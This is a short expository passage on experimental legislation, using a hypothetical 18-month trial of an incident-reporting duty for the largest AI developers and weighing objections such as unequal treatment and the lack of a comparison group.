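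Experimental legislation can limit the harm from mistakes when lawmakers are unsure what will work. Lawmakers apply a rule to a limited group or for a limited time, study the results, and then decide whether to extend, change or drop it. France's constitution has explicitly allowed such laws since 2003. A legislature could try the incident-reporting duty on the largest AI developers for 18 months and count how many reports were useful and how many serious events went unreported. The usual objection is that the law treats similar people differently during the trial. There are also so few frontier AI developers that a trial would have almost no comparison group, so it could show whether the duty is workable but not how much harm it prevents.
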